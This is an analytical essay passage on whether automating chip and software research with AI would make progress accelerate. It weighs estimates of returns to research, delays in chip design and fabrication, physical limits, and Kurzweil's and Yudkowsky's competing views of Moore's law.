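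Now suppose machines do the research and their effort is proportional to the performance of chips, because a fixed budget buys twice as many machine researchers when chips are twice as good. Substituting *A* for *S* gives

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ−β).

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if *r* > 1. With λ = 1, difficulty would still hold the growth rate back by 7% a year at first. But effort would now grow at 35% a year instead of 7%, so the growth rate would begin to rise by 28% a year.

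Each doubling takes 2^(−(λ−β)) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1, that gives the following schedule.

| Returns to research (*r*) | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Years for ten doublings, if the first takes two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rising difficulty (β = 0) | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 4.7 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 12.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2,046 |

The first row is Yudkowsky's series. At the historical rate, rising difficulty would add only about eight months to his four years. At *r* = 0.5, progress would nearly stop, even though effort kept growing with performance.

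The historical record gives the ratio of λ to β but not each exponent separately. A lower λ with the same *r* doesn't change whether growth accelerates, but makes the acceleration gentler.

Ord defines *r* differently, as 1 + λ − β, the whole exponent on *A* in the equation for *A*'s absolute rate of change. His threshold for acceleration is also 1, but a returns-to-research figure of 5 becomes 1.8 on his scale when λ = 1. An *r* above 1 is evidence of acceleration but much weaker evidence of anything close to an infinity, because growth can accelerate without being hyperbolic.

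### How reliable the figure of 5 is

The estimate depends on which research one counts. Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions, and the last column of the table divides 35% by the growth in effort under each.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | Implied *r* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow: each firm's R&D weighted by the share of its patents in semiconductors | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
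| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Broad: all R&D at specialist firms, with less weight on conglomerates and newer firms in other chip markets | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The Intel figure is misleadingly high, because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971 and a much larger share later. An early draft by Bloom and colleagues put the industry's rise at 75-fold, which would make *r* about 3.5. All of these estimates of *r* are well above 1, so the conclusion that growth would accelerate holds even if the measurements of research effort contain large errors.

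Chip research also gets only mildly harder with each doubling of performance, by the standards of other fields. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 0.2 for Moore's law, compared with 3.4 for the US economy and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields. With λ = 1, *r* would be about 0.3 for the economy and at most 0.2 for corn. Research productivity in semiconductors fell quickly because the industry expanded its research rapidly and made so much progress, not because each doubling of performance made the next one much harder.

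Other inputs may make *r* look higher than it is. Chip research benefits from discoveries in fields such as materials science, which the industry's research budgets don't include. Bloom and colleagues point out that this can't explain falling productivity, since free ideas from elsewhere would raise it. But if machines accelerated chip research and not the other sciences, the same increase in effort might achieve less than it did in the past. The historical figure for *r* also includes the feedback from chip design tools that Sullivan pointed to.

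The larger problem is that Bloom and colleagues counted transistors, and only up to 2014, while the loop depends on how much computing a research budget buys now. The next table combines more recent rates of hardware progress with the old 6.8% growth in effort. The GPU and general-purpose processor figures come from Coyle and Hampton, and the AI chip figure comes from Epoch AI.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year (continuous) | Implied *r* |
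| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips, performance per dollar | 2023–25 | 40% | 5.9 |
| GPUs, performance per dollar | 2015–22 | 19% | 2.8 |
| Transistor density, TSMC's 3-nanometre to 2-nanometre process | 2022–25 | 5% | 0.7 |
| General-purpose processors, performance per dollar | 2015–22 | 3% | 0.5 |

These figures are rough and cover short periods, and research can take years to affect products. If effort has grown faster than 6.8% a year since 2014, the figures are also too high. Still, they show that the answer now depends on how chip progress is measured. AI chips have improved fast enough to imply acceleration, but mainly because designers got more arithmetic out of each transistor. If designers run out of ways to do that and have to rely on denser or cheaper transistors, *r* could fall below 1. On Shah's figures for transistor cost, it would be near zero.

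### Counting only the thinking

Bloom and colleagues measured effort in "effective researchers", which the OECD explains is the number of scientists the whole R&D budget could have employed, not a headcount. Part of that budget paid for equipment and materials. Better AI directly supplies only the thinking, so an *r* of 5 overstates what AI would achieve.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), which its publisher calls a rough research note, makes this adjustment. It starts from an *r* of about 5 for all the inputs to hardware research and assumes that human thinking makes up 60% of them. One way to model this is

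total input = thinking^0.6 × equipment^0.4.

Doubling both doubles total input, and performance then doubles five times. Doubling only the thinking multiplies total input by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, which is six-tenths of a doubling. Performance then doubles 0.6 × 5 = 3 times, so *r* is 3.

Doubling times also shrink more slowly. With equipment fixed, λ falls from 1 to 0.6 while β stays at 0.2, so each doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the last. If the first takes two years, ten doublings take 7.7 years instead of 4.7, which is still much less than the 20 years they would take on the old trend.

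This formula assumes that more thinking can always make up for a lack of equipment. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 here. If it were 0.75, then without new equipment, ten times as much thinking would raise total input 3.2-fold instead of 4-fold, and a thousand times as much would raise it 10-fold instead of 63-fold. No amount of thinking could raise it more than about 16-fold. Because of that limit, and because β is above zero, a loop that added only thinking would eventually slow down, however high *r* was at the start.

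Forethought then estimates that *r* might double from 3 to about 6, because better chips allow a laboratory to train more capable AI as well as run more copies. It lowers this to about 4 because easy improvements run out, and lowers it further by an unstated amount because experts see limits approaching for current chip technology. The doubling is the least certain step, because it requires estimating how much more a smarter researcher achieves, and there is little evidence on that.

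Forethought estimates about a 65% chance that the chip-technology loop alone would sustain accelerating progress, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. If *r* were known to be even close to 4 and the equation were right, acceleration would be nearly certain. The other 35% must therefore reflect doubt about whether the historical relationship still holds or whether extra intelligence would help as much as expected.

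For software, Forethought cites Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6 that includes both strong acceleration and rapid slowing. The underlying figures also vary widely, from 0.8 for computer chess to about 1.4 for training image classifiers, with linear programming (a common optimisation method) at 1.1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also considers the evidence on software inconclusive, but judges hyperbolic growth plausible enough that developers should prepare for it. Forethought gives the software loop about a 50% chance of accelerating by itself.

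Two loops can accelerate together even when neither would alone, because better chips and better software both add to research effort. Forethought therefore adds their values of *r*, so if each loop had an *r* of 0.6, the total would be 1.2 and progress would accelerate. Forethought estimates a 75% chance that software and chip technology would accelerate together, and 90% if AI and robots also built the chip factories.

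Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend this idea in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, which models a network of research fields where progress in one raises productivity in others. They add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks didn't prevent this if automation spread fast enough.

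The simulation shows that chip research can take part in an explosion without being fully automated or having a high *r* of its own. But its result depends on returns to software research, which are much less certain than the historical returns to hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly concludes that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, and calls the existing evidence "preliminary and sometimes mixed".

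### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the rising difficulty of research would stop an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. For example, drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad cites the 18-fold fall in semiconductor research productivity as a prime example of the same problem.

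He also argues that machines would not escape it. They could cope better than people with a growing stock of knowledge, but the easy discoveries would still be gone, because fishing-out is "a feature of problems, not agents". Even a small decline in research productivity, he argues, would become very large over many cycles of self-improvement.

Thorstad is right that machines would face the same problems, but in a feedback loop research effort compounds too. With β = 0.2, ten doublings of chip performance reduce research productivity to a quarter of its starting level. If effort grows in proportion to performance, it rises 1,024-fold, so the pace of progress rises 256-fold. Progress slows only if β is larger than λ, as it seems to be for corn yields. Moore's law is a poor example for Thorstad's case because its β was the lowest that Bloom and colleagues reported, apart from one measure of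 cotton yields on which research became more productive. The essay *Draft for comment* similarly argues that although ideas do get harder to find, this alone doesn't imply economic stagnation.

Thorstad uses the same figures against an argument by Bostrom. In Bostrom's model, machine intelligence improves at a rate equal to design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom assumed that capability had doubled every 18 months on roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance fell in inverse proportion to capability. Thorstad correctly objects that effort was far from constant, and he concludes that the evidence points to increasing recalcitrance in hardware.

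But that conclusion relies on the effort needed for each *doubling* of capability, which rose. Bostrom's equation uses the effort needed for each additional *unit*, which fell enormously. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, recalcitrance is inversely proportional to capability to the power 0.8 instead of 1. This correction slows Bostrom's acceleration somewhat but doesn't remove it.

Thorstad's point about intelligence growing more slowly than hardware is a greater threat to the argument. The condition *r* > 1 assumes that doubling chip performance doubles research effort. If effort grows only as *A*^α, where *A* is chip performance, acceleration requires *r* > 1/α. With *r* = 5, α must exceed 0.2, which means that doubling chip performance must raise effort by more than about 15%. Twice the computing power can run twice as many copies of the same AI, so this condition seems easy to meet unless the copies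 mostly repeat one another's work.

Rising difficulty eventually cancels the acceleration if research effort grows only with the logarithm of computing power, as Felten suggested for skill. If effort is 1 + ln *A*, where computing power *A* starts at 1, and λ = 1 and β = 0.2 as before, the pace of progress rises to about 2.2 times its starting level after nearly six doublings of *A*. It falls back to its starting level after about nineteen doublings and keeps slowing. Progress would still speed up for a time, but its growth would be far from hyperbolic.

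Returns could also worsen as chips improve. Thorstad doubts that fast progress can continue long enough to make machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people, though he doesn't deny that early progress can be fast. Suppose research effort keeps pace with performance, but β starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.1 with each doubling. After eight doublings, β reaches 1 and acceleration stops. By then chips would be 256 times as good and progress about 12 times as fast as at the start. A forecaster who extended the old trend would be badly wrong about those eight doublings, even if Thorstad were right about what came after them.

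## AI in chip making, and the delays and limits that remain

In the equations for rising difficulty, better chips help researchers immediately, but engineers actually have to design a chip, test it and manufacture it in quantity before anyone can run an AI on it. AI speeds up some of these steps far more than others. Computers were doing much of the design work long before AI could, so there is some older evidence on how much improvements in computers help people make further improvements.

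### The Intel thought experiment

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, his 2008 post about uploaded chip researchers, Yudkowsky also considered human engineers. He imagined Intel's staff using only computers from 1998, or using computers from 2018 that were sealed so that nobody could learn how to copy them. With a doubling every 18 months, computing power changes about 100-fold in ten years. Yudkowsky guessed that the doubling time would change little, perhaps to 19 months with the older computers or 17 with the newer ones. He doubted that a lack of computing was holding Intel's engineers back, because the company probably spent far less on computers than on salaries and fabs.

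Yudkowsky had never worked at Intel and invited corrections. One commenter replied that modern chips are too complex to design without modern computers, because engineers have to simulate a chip to find its errors before they manufacture it. Yudkowsky answered that Intel could link many 1998 machines and still spend only a small part of its income on them. He said that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be an exception.

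A commenter named Jed, who had worked at Intel, including two years in manufacturing process development, explained that a chip's speed depends on its slowest chains of circuits. Engineers find these chains with physical simulations, and a better simulation lets them leave smaller safety margins. Linking many old computers would have been a poor substitute for faster ones, because software that runs well on many processors is hard to write and even harder to change. Jed estimated that computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles hundreds of times faster. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't known Intel relied so heavily on physical simulation.

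But chips would not have improved hundreds of times faster, because the manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, and improving the process takes physical experiments, many of which would go no faster with better computers. Jed therefore conservatively assumed that process development would continue at its old pace. Intel would have had little reason to redesign the same number of transistors hundreds of times, so Jed expected it to try more radical designs. For example, only about a tenth of a chip's devices changed state on each tick of the clock. Ignoring the extra heat, using all of them on every tick would have produced a single tenfold gain, equal to about five years of the old trend.

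The replies therefore answer Yudkowsky's guess about the 1998 computers better than his guess about the 2018 ones. Engineers can't finish a modern design without enough computing, but if they have much more than enough, they finish sooner and then still have to wait for the fab.

Clock speeds had stalled a few years before this exchange. Another commenter argued that if Intel depended on ever-faster single processors, the trend should have broken down, or else sped up once Intel could buy more processors. Parallel software would have kept the old pace only if it happened to improve at just the right rate. Transistor counts did keep rising, which is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that computing was not the main constraint. Jed attributed the continued growth to programmers gradually learning to spread simulations over dozens or hundreds of processors.

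### What AI does in chip design

In today's version of the test, engineers would get AI that does some of the engineering, which is a larger change than getting a faster computer. To design a chip, engineers write its logic as code, and software translates the code into a network of simple gates. They decide where the large blocks go on the silicon, which is called floorplanning, and then wire everything together. They also check that the design behaves as it should, which is called verification. At tape-out, the team sends the finished layout to the fab. The fab makes patterned plates called masks and uses light to project their patterns onto wafers, which is called lithography.

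Google's AlphaChip is the best-known AI system for floorplanning. It places blocks one at a time, then receives a score for the finished layout based on estimated wire length and crowding. It can train on earlier chips before it starts a new one. In *Nature* in 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported that it produced layouts in under six hours that were at least as good as those of human experts, who could take months. Google has used it in several generations of its TPUs. By the company's own figures, it placed 10 blocks on the TPU v5e and 25 on the later v6e, and shortened the wiring by 3.2% and 6.2% compared with layouts by Google's engineers.

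Other researchers dispute how much of an advance this was. In 2023 Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that it usually did no better than commercial software or simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that tries random changes and tends to keep the helpful ones. Goldie, Mirhoseini and the Google scientist Jeff Dean replied that the San Diego team had not first trained the method on earlier chips, had used much less computing power and had stopped training too soon. The first point is a serious flaw in the replication, since learning from earlier chips was central to the original claim. But outsiders can't repeat Google's comparison on its TPU blocks, because the company keeps those designs secret. Even if Google is entirely right, the time saved is more impressive than the improvement in the layout, since wires that are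 6% shorter in some parts of a chip add little to a trend that doubles performance per dollar every couple of years.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to write many variants of a program, scores them automatically and builds on the best ones. It found unnecessary bits in a circuit that multiplies matrices, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU. But according to Google DeepMind's technical paper, ordinary design software found the same improvement at a later step. AlphaEvolve helped more with software. It made one heavily used routine in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1%.

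In verification, too, speeding up one task doesn't speed up the whole project by as much. In 2023 the design-software company Synopsys reported that its AI tools had helped the chipmaker Renesas reduce gaps in its test coverage by up to a factor of ten and raise verification productivity by up to 30%. Both figures are best cases from a company that sells the tools.

Light blurs details smaller than its wavelength, so lithography engineers have to calculate a distorted mask pattern that will print as the shape they want. Nvidia said in 2023 that GPUs and new software could do this up to 40 times faster, cutting the computing time for a mask from two weeks to one night. A year later it said that generative AI had doubled the speed again. Most of the gain therefore came from running the calculation on better chips, which is the kind of feedback Jed described. The fab still has to make the physical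 mask and expose the wafers.

By September 2026, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which dominate the market for chip-design software, were all selling AI agents for chip design. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) notes that the companies mean different things by "autonomous" and that the older design tools still check the agents' work.

According to devtake's *An AI agent built a working RISC-V CPU from a 219-word prompt*, an agent from the startup Verkor turned a 219-word specification into a finished processor layout in 12 hours, the first reported fully autonomous run of this kind. In simulation on a 7-nanometre process, the processor ran at 1.48 GHz and performed about as well as an Intel Celeron from 2010. Intel's human designers had reached that performance 16 years earlier with much larger transistors, so the agent made poorer use of better technology.

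The strongest example at the frontier is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, which is meant for running trained models, not training new ones. OpenAI (2026) says that it and the chip company Broadcom took Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and that OpenAI's own models sped up parts of the design and optimisation. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* says an advanced chip usually takes two to three years from concept to tape-out. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, tested Jalapeño in OpenAI's laboratories and found its performance industry-leading, which is unusual for a company's first chip.

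The comparison exaggerates the time saved, because the two timelines start at different points. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out and say design work began in mid-2024. Those 16 months are probably closer to what people mean by "from concept", and they are between a third and just over a half less than the usual time. It is also unclear how much of the saving came from AI, since the companies haven't said how extensively they used it, according to Tom's Hardware. They had other advantages, including Broadcom's experience and a chip with one narrow purpose. So Jalapeño is good evidence that a team with AI can design a leading chip quickly, but it can't show how much longer the same team would have taken without AI.

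### How one slow step limits the whole process

If design of Jalapeño began in mid-2024 and tape-out came 16 months later, the design was finished around autumn 2025. OpenAI planned the first deployment for the end of 2026, so making, testing and installing the first chips takes about 14 months, almost as long as the design. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that the company expected only a limited number of systems in 2026 and more capacity in 2027.

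Suppose a typical chip needs 24 months of design and then the same 14 months before its first use. In the table, only the design gets faster.

| Speed of design work (usual speed = 1) | Design (months) | After tape-out (months) | Total (months) | Overall speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24 | 14 | 38 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 | 26 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 14 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 14 | 14.24 | 2.67 |
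| Infinite | 0 | 14 | 14 | 2.71 |

This is Amdahl's law again. If a share *p* of the original time becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes

1/(1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

times as fast, which can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*). Design takes 63% of the time here, so no designer, however fast, could speed up the process more than 2.7-fold. The limit also changes what is worth improving. Once design is ten times as fast, making it a hundred times as fast saves about two months. Shortening the other steps by about 15% would save just as much.

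Companies partly avoid such delays by working on several generations at once. Axios reports that OpenAI was already well into developing a second chip and had begun to plan a third. This overlap lets a company release a chip every year even if each takes three years to develop. But the designers of the second chip can't yet run their AI on the first or learn from how it performs in use, so the overlap doesn't shorten the time it takes for one chip to help create the next.

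Developing new manufacturing processes involves a similar delay. A wafer can spend three months or more in an advanced fab, going through more than a thousand steps. If every experiment needed a complete wafer, and each one depended on the last, a team could fit only about 12 into the three years that TSMC took to move from its 3-nanometre process to N2. Engineers run many variants side by side and test partly finished wafers to get answers sooner. Thinking faster between rounds would save very little time, but better researchers could choose more informative experiments and need fewer rounds, and good enough simulations could replace some experiments.

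A fixed delay does not limit how much a technology improves in each cycle. Suppose every cycle takes a year. If each one doubles performance, chips are 32 times as good after five years. If the cycles instead bring gains of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times, chips are about 33,000 times as good, and growth is far faster than exponential even though no cycle took less than a year. Recent manufacturing gives little reason to expect this, since N2 raised transistor density by only about 15%, though a smarter designer might make larger improvements.

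### Software, chip technology and chip production

Davidson and colleagues trace the delays through their three feedback loops.

| Loop | Work that AI would take over | Main delay | What could shorten it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | About three months to train a new model | Improving trained models instead of training new ones; faster chips and algorithms |
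| Chip technology | All the thinking done by hardware researchers at companies such as Nvidia and TSMC | Months to bring new technology into fabs, and many more to make enough chips | Designs that need no new factory equipment; giving more of the new chips to AI research |
| Chip production | All the labour of building and running fabs, from mining onward | Years to build a fab | Robots and new construction methods |

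The software loop can sometimes run much faster than once every three months. After training, developers can improve a model by fine-tuning it on new examples or by giving it better tools and instructions, and they can test some of these changes within a day. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that selected improvements of this kind each raised performance as much as increasing training compute 5- to 30-fold would. They expect the gains from such changes to run out eventually, after which the time needed to train new models would again limit the loop's speed.

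For chip technology, the delay depends on the type of change. A fab can start making a new design within weeks if the design uses an existing process. A better lithography machine takes much longer because the Dutch company ASML has to build it and a fab has to install it. Advances in basic materials science can take longer still.

Even a fab that starts at once needs time to make enough chips to add much computing power. Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many AI chips as already exist would take about 12 months, based on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which had been doubling every year. Suppose fabs make chips steadily at that rate, and designers double the performance of each new chip. After one month, the world has about 8% more computing power than it would have had with the old design. After a year, it has 50% more. Doubling the performance of new chips therefore increases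 the number or speed of machine researchers by much less, unless AI companies give the new chips to those researchers first.

AI would probably take over chip research later than software research. AI companies can record their own programmers at work and train on the data, but much of the chip-making expertise belongs to specialists at other companies, who pass it on through something like an apprenticeship. Hardware experiments also often need a laboratory, whereas a computer can check many software experiments automatically.

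The chip production loop has the longest delay. In a 2021 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, John VerWey found that fabs around the world had taken an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production. In the United States, the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 days in the 2010s. TSMC's first fab in Arizona took about three and a half years, from 2021 to late 2024. These large differences between places and periods suggest that permits, local skills and management account for part of the delay, so some of it could be removed without new technology. The rest is harder to remove because a fab has to stay almost free of dust and vibration, and it needs specialised machines that take many months to build.

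Chips also need data centres, which can be built faster. The company xAI said it built the first stage of its Colossus supercomputer, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days. It used an existing factory building and brought in its own generators. New sites of that size usually take a year or more to build, and connecting them to the electricity grid can take even longer. More data centres would not help much if fabs were already selling every chip they could make.

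Davidson and colleagues think each loop can move faster than its slowest part. They expect AI to take over the quick steps first, and the resulting progress to help shorten the slow ones. They also argue that the slowest work often contributes little to progress, and that chip design and ASML's research matter more than basic materials science. The first argument is sound if AI can shorten the slow steps, but the table of design speeds shows what happens if it can't. The second fits the recent record for AI chips, whose gains came mainly from design.

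Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios that they find fairly plausible:

- In a gradual one, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up only after AI and robots take over chip production as well as research.
- In a bumpy one, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows down, and hardware takes over later.
- In a rapid one, software improves by six or more orders of magnitude within months, which produces AI capable enough to shorten the delays in chip making.

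In all three cases, chip performance would depart from its past trend only after new designs reached the fabs, and the total supply of computing would do so even later.

### How far away the physical limits are

Even if delays don't stop an explosion, physical limits eventually will. Davidson and colleagues estimate how much each loop could add to effective compute before it reached a limit. The last column below shows how long this would take if recent rates continued. These rates are a threefold yearly gain in software efficiency, a 49% yearly gain in chip performance per dollar and a 1.7-fold yearly rise in spending, used as a rough stand-in for the number of chips.

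| Source of improvement | Room left (orders of magnitude) | Years to use it up at recent rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | About 12 (13 in the paper's summary) | 25 |
| Chip technology, current type of chip | About 2 | 12 |
| Chip technology, close to Landauer's limit | About 6 in total | 35 |
| Chip production, with energy captured on Earth | About 5 | 22 |

Effective compute is a product of several factors, so their orders of magnitude add, and 12, 6 and 5 make 23. Capturing all the energy the Sun emits would add another nine, because the Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as reaches the Earth.

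The figure for chips relies on a limit that the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer described in 1961. A bit can be either 0 or 1. Erasing it leaves a single known state, whatever its value was before, and the lost information has to go somewhere. It goes into the surroundings as heat. The least energy this takes is

*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit.

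Landauer's limit gives a rough estimate of how much more efficient chips could become. Nvidia's H100 draws about 700 watts and can do about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so each operation uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules. That is enough energy to erase about 240 million bits at Landauer's limit. An arithmetic circuit has to discard many intermediate results, so one operation erases more than one bit. Chips could become a million times as efficient if each operation erases 240 bits, but only 100,000 times as efficient if it erases 2,400.

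Landauer's limit applies only to computing that erases information. Reversible computing, which keeps enough information to run each step backward, could in principle use less energy, but nobody has built a practical reversible computer that competes with ordinary chips. Engineers may also stop well short of the limit. Today's transistors use far more energy than the theoretical minimum in order to switch reliably, and moving data along wires also uses energy, so the estimated improvement left for the current type of chip is only two orders of magnitude, or between six and seven doublings. Further improvement would require a new kind of device.

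Energy efficiency is also different from price-performance. An H100 running at full power for five years uses about 31,000 kilowatt-hours, or roughly $2,500 of electricity at 8 cents each. The chip has typically cost around $30,000. Even free electricity would have saved less than a tenth of the combined cost, so a chip that used a millionth of the energy would not deliver a million times as much computing per dollar. Efficiency helps mostly because a cooler chip can keep more of its transistors working at once, but manufacturers still have to make those transistors cheaply.

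The software figure is even less certain. Davidson and colleagues assume that training the first AI to match top human experts will take 10^29 FLOP, whereas a person learns with about 10^24. Human learning shows that such efficiency is possible, which accounts for five of the figure's 12 orders of magnitude. The other seven are an estimate of how much better than the human brain a learning system could be, and Davidson and colleagues call the uncertainty very wide. If training that first AI took only 10^27 FLOP, the five orders of magnitude would shrink to three, because developers would already have made the other gains.

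The more distant the limits on chip performance are, the more progress can accelerate before reaching them. Suppose the first doubling of performance takes two years and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. If the limit were two orders of magnitude away, doublings would take about a year by the time progress stopped. If it were six orders of magnitude away, or about 20 doublings, they would take about three months.

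But we can't infer how fast progress will approach a limit from how far away the limit is. If each doubling took 10% more time than the last, the same 20 doublings would take about 115 years, compared with 18 years in the accelerating case. Progress can also stop far short of a physical limit, as it did with clock speeds. Heat stalled them at a few billion cycles per second, although individual transistors can switch hundreds of billions of times per second.

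Davidson and colleagues also consider how fast progress could get, and find it conceivable that effective compute could double about once a day, roughly 100 times the recent pace. Their example for production is the fruit fly, which grows from egg to adult in a week and can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a population, including its brains, can double in about a day. They acknowledge that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs as a chip can. Flies also start with food that already contains most of the complex molecules they need, whereas a chip industry has to purify its own materials and build its own machines. The example shows that physics allows complex computing devices to multiply very quickly, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how long a fab would take to build another fab.

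## Whether to trust the measured curve or a model of its causes

In 2001 Yudkowsky met Ray Kurzweil and asked about a chart showing when $1,000 would buy a computer as powerful as a human brain, then one a thousand times as powerful, then one a billion times as powerful. A single Moore's law line, in the looser sense of computing power per dollar, ran through all three points. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend a trend observed under human engineers into a world of minds with a billion times as much computing power. Kurzweil replied that the trend would continue because superintelligent machines would develop the technologies it needed.

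Kurzweil treated the curve as fundamental and assumed that the machines would do whatever kept it on schedule. Yudkowsky thought the curve depended on the engineers, so he expected faster engineers to make hardware improve faster. He warns that Kurzweil was answering on the spot, and notes that Sandberg thought Kurzweil had since changed his position. Others still treat the curve as fundamental. *The Moore's Law Update* (2024), an investor's essay, calls Moore's law "exogenous to the economy", meaning that economic events don't determine it.

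### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology is an evolutionary process in which each stage supplies better tools for building the next, so progress is exponential. Any single technology follows an S-curve: it grows slowly, then quickly, then plateaus. Another technology then replaces it. By his count, integrated circuits were the fifth technology to sustain the trend, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

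He also claimed that the exponent was growing. When he plotted 49 machines' speed per $1,000 on a logarithmic scale, the line curved upward instead of running straight. Computing per dollar had doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and *V* the computing power a dollar buys. Kurzweil explained the basic exponential by assuming that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V* because computers help people design computers. *W* then grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. To explain why the exponent itself grows, he added that spending on computing also rises exponentially. *W* then grows at a rate proportional to spending times *V*, so its percentage growth rate rises with spending.

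Kurzweil's model therefore already contains the feedback that Yudkowsky thought was missing. It stays exponential because of the first assumption, the only one under which Moravec's curve also returned to an exponential. Kurzweil called this assumption conservative because innovations usually multiply one another's effects. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, showed that stronger feedback leads to infinity. He rejected that result because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because the data fitted a growing exponent. He preferred a growth rate of *W* + *W* ln *W*, which gives Moravec's curve between the exponential and the hyperbolic.

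The first assumption fits the era of human research badly. If people did nearly all the thinking and *V* were proportional to *W*, computing power would eventually have grown only as fast as research effort. Research effort grew about 7% a year on Bloom and colleagues' figures, while transistor counts grew 35% a year. The equations match the record only if computers were already doing most of the research on new computers, which is implausible for the mechanical calculators of 1910.

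Kurzweil's later descriptions leave out the growing exponent. His 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer* describes price-performance from 1939 to 2023 as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. In a Science Friday interview, *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he called it "an absolutely straight line". Starting in 1939 excludes most of the slow early period that made the 2001 plot bend. Nordhaus's larger set of machines also shows a sharp break around 1944 and uneven growth after it, not steady acceleration.

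The formula he fitted to twentieth-century data in 2001 implied that computing per dollar would grow about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. The 2024 book reports growth of about 11,200-fold since 2005, a twentieth of what the formula implied. Computing per dollar still doubled about every 16 months, but that is slower than the one-year doubling he reported in 2001. His chart also tracks the best machine available at each date, so it rises faster than Epoch AI's averages of what buyers paid for.

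Forecasts depend heavily on whether growth is exponential or super-exponential. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023), a forum post, extended Kurzweil's super-exponential curve by eye and got about a 1,000-fold improvement by 2030, against about 10-fold for an ordinary exponential. Kurzweil's published formula gives about 260-fold for the same seven years. The post argues for the super-exponential curve on the grounds that a trend fitted to recent data captures only one technology as it levels off. That could be true, but the post's curve implied growth of about 110% a year in 2023, and Epoch AI found 49% a year from 2023 to 2025.

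The 2001 essay also contains something very close to Yudkowsky's objection. Kurzweil wrote that scientists a million times more intelligent than today's, and thinking a million times faster, would make a century of progress in an hour. At the one-year doubling time he reported, a century of progress in computing is a hundred doublings. Yet in the essay's timetable, $1,000 buys one human brain's worth of computing in 2023 and ten billion brains' worth in 2049, or one doubling about every nine months. Researchers thinking at a million times human speed would spend nearly 800,000 subjective years on each of those doublings.

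Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, wrote that besides measuring a trend, a forecaster must check that technologies capable of continuing it exist and will not level off too soon. He used this check on causes to assess whether the trend might slow down, but it could also show that the trend might speed up.

### Why a forecaster might prefer the curve

Yudkowsky presents the opposing case in a dialogue. The first speaker points out that anyone can count the transistors on a chip, but nobody has measured "knowledge" or "difficulty". A forecaster who invents such quantities can invent others that give a different answer. The speaker therefore considers it safer to extend the observed curve.

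Since then Bloom and colleagues have measured something close to difficulty. But estimates of the returns to research based on such measurements range from 0.5 to 5.9, depending on the hardware data. Ten doublings would take about two thousand years at the low end and under five years at the high end. Farmer and Lafond widened their error bars for transistor costs, but ten years ahead these still span only average doubling times from 11 months to 2.6 years. A causal model can therefore include the right causes and still give a much vaguer forecast than the curve.

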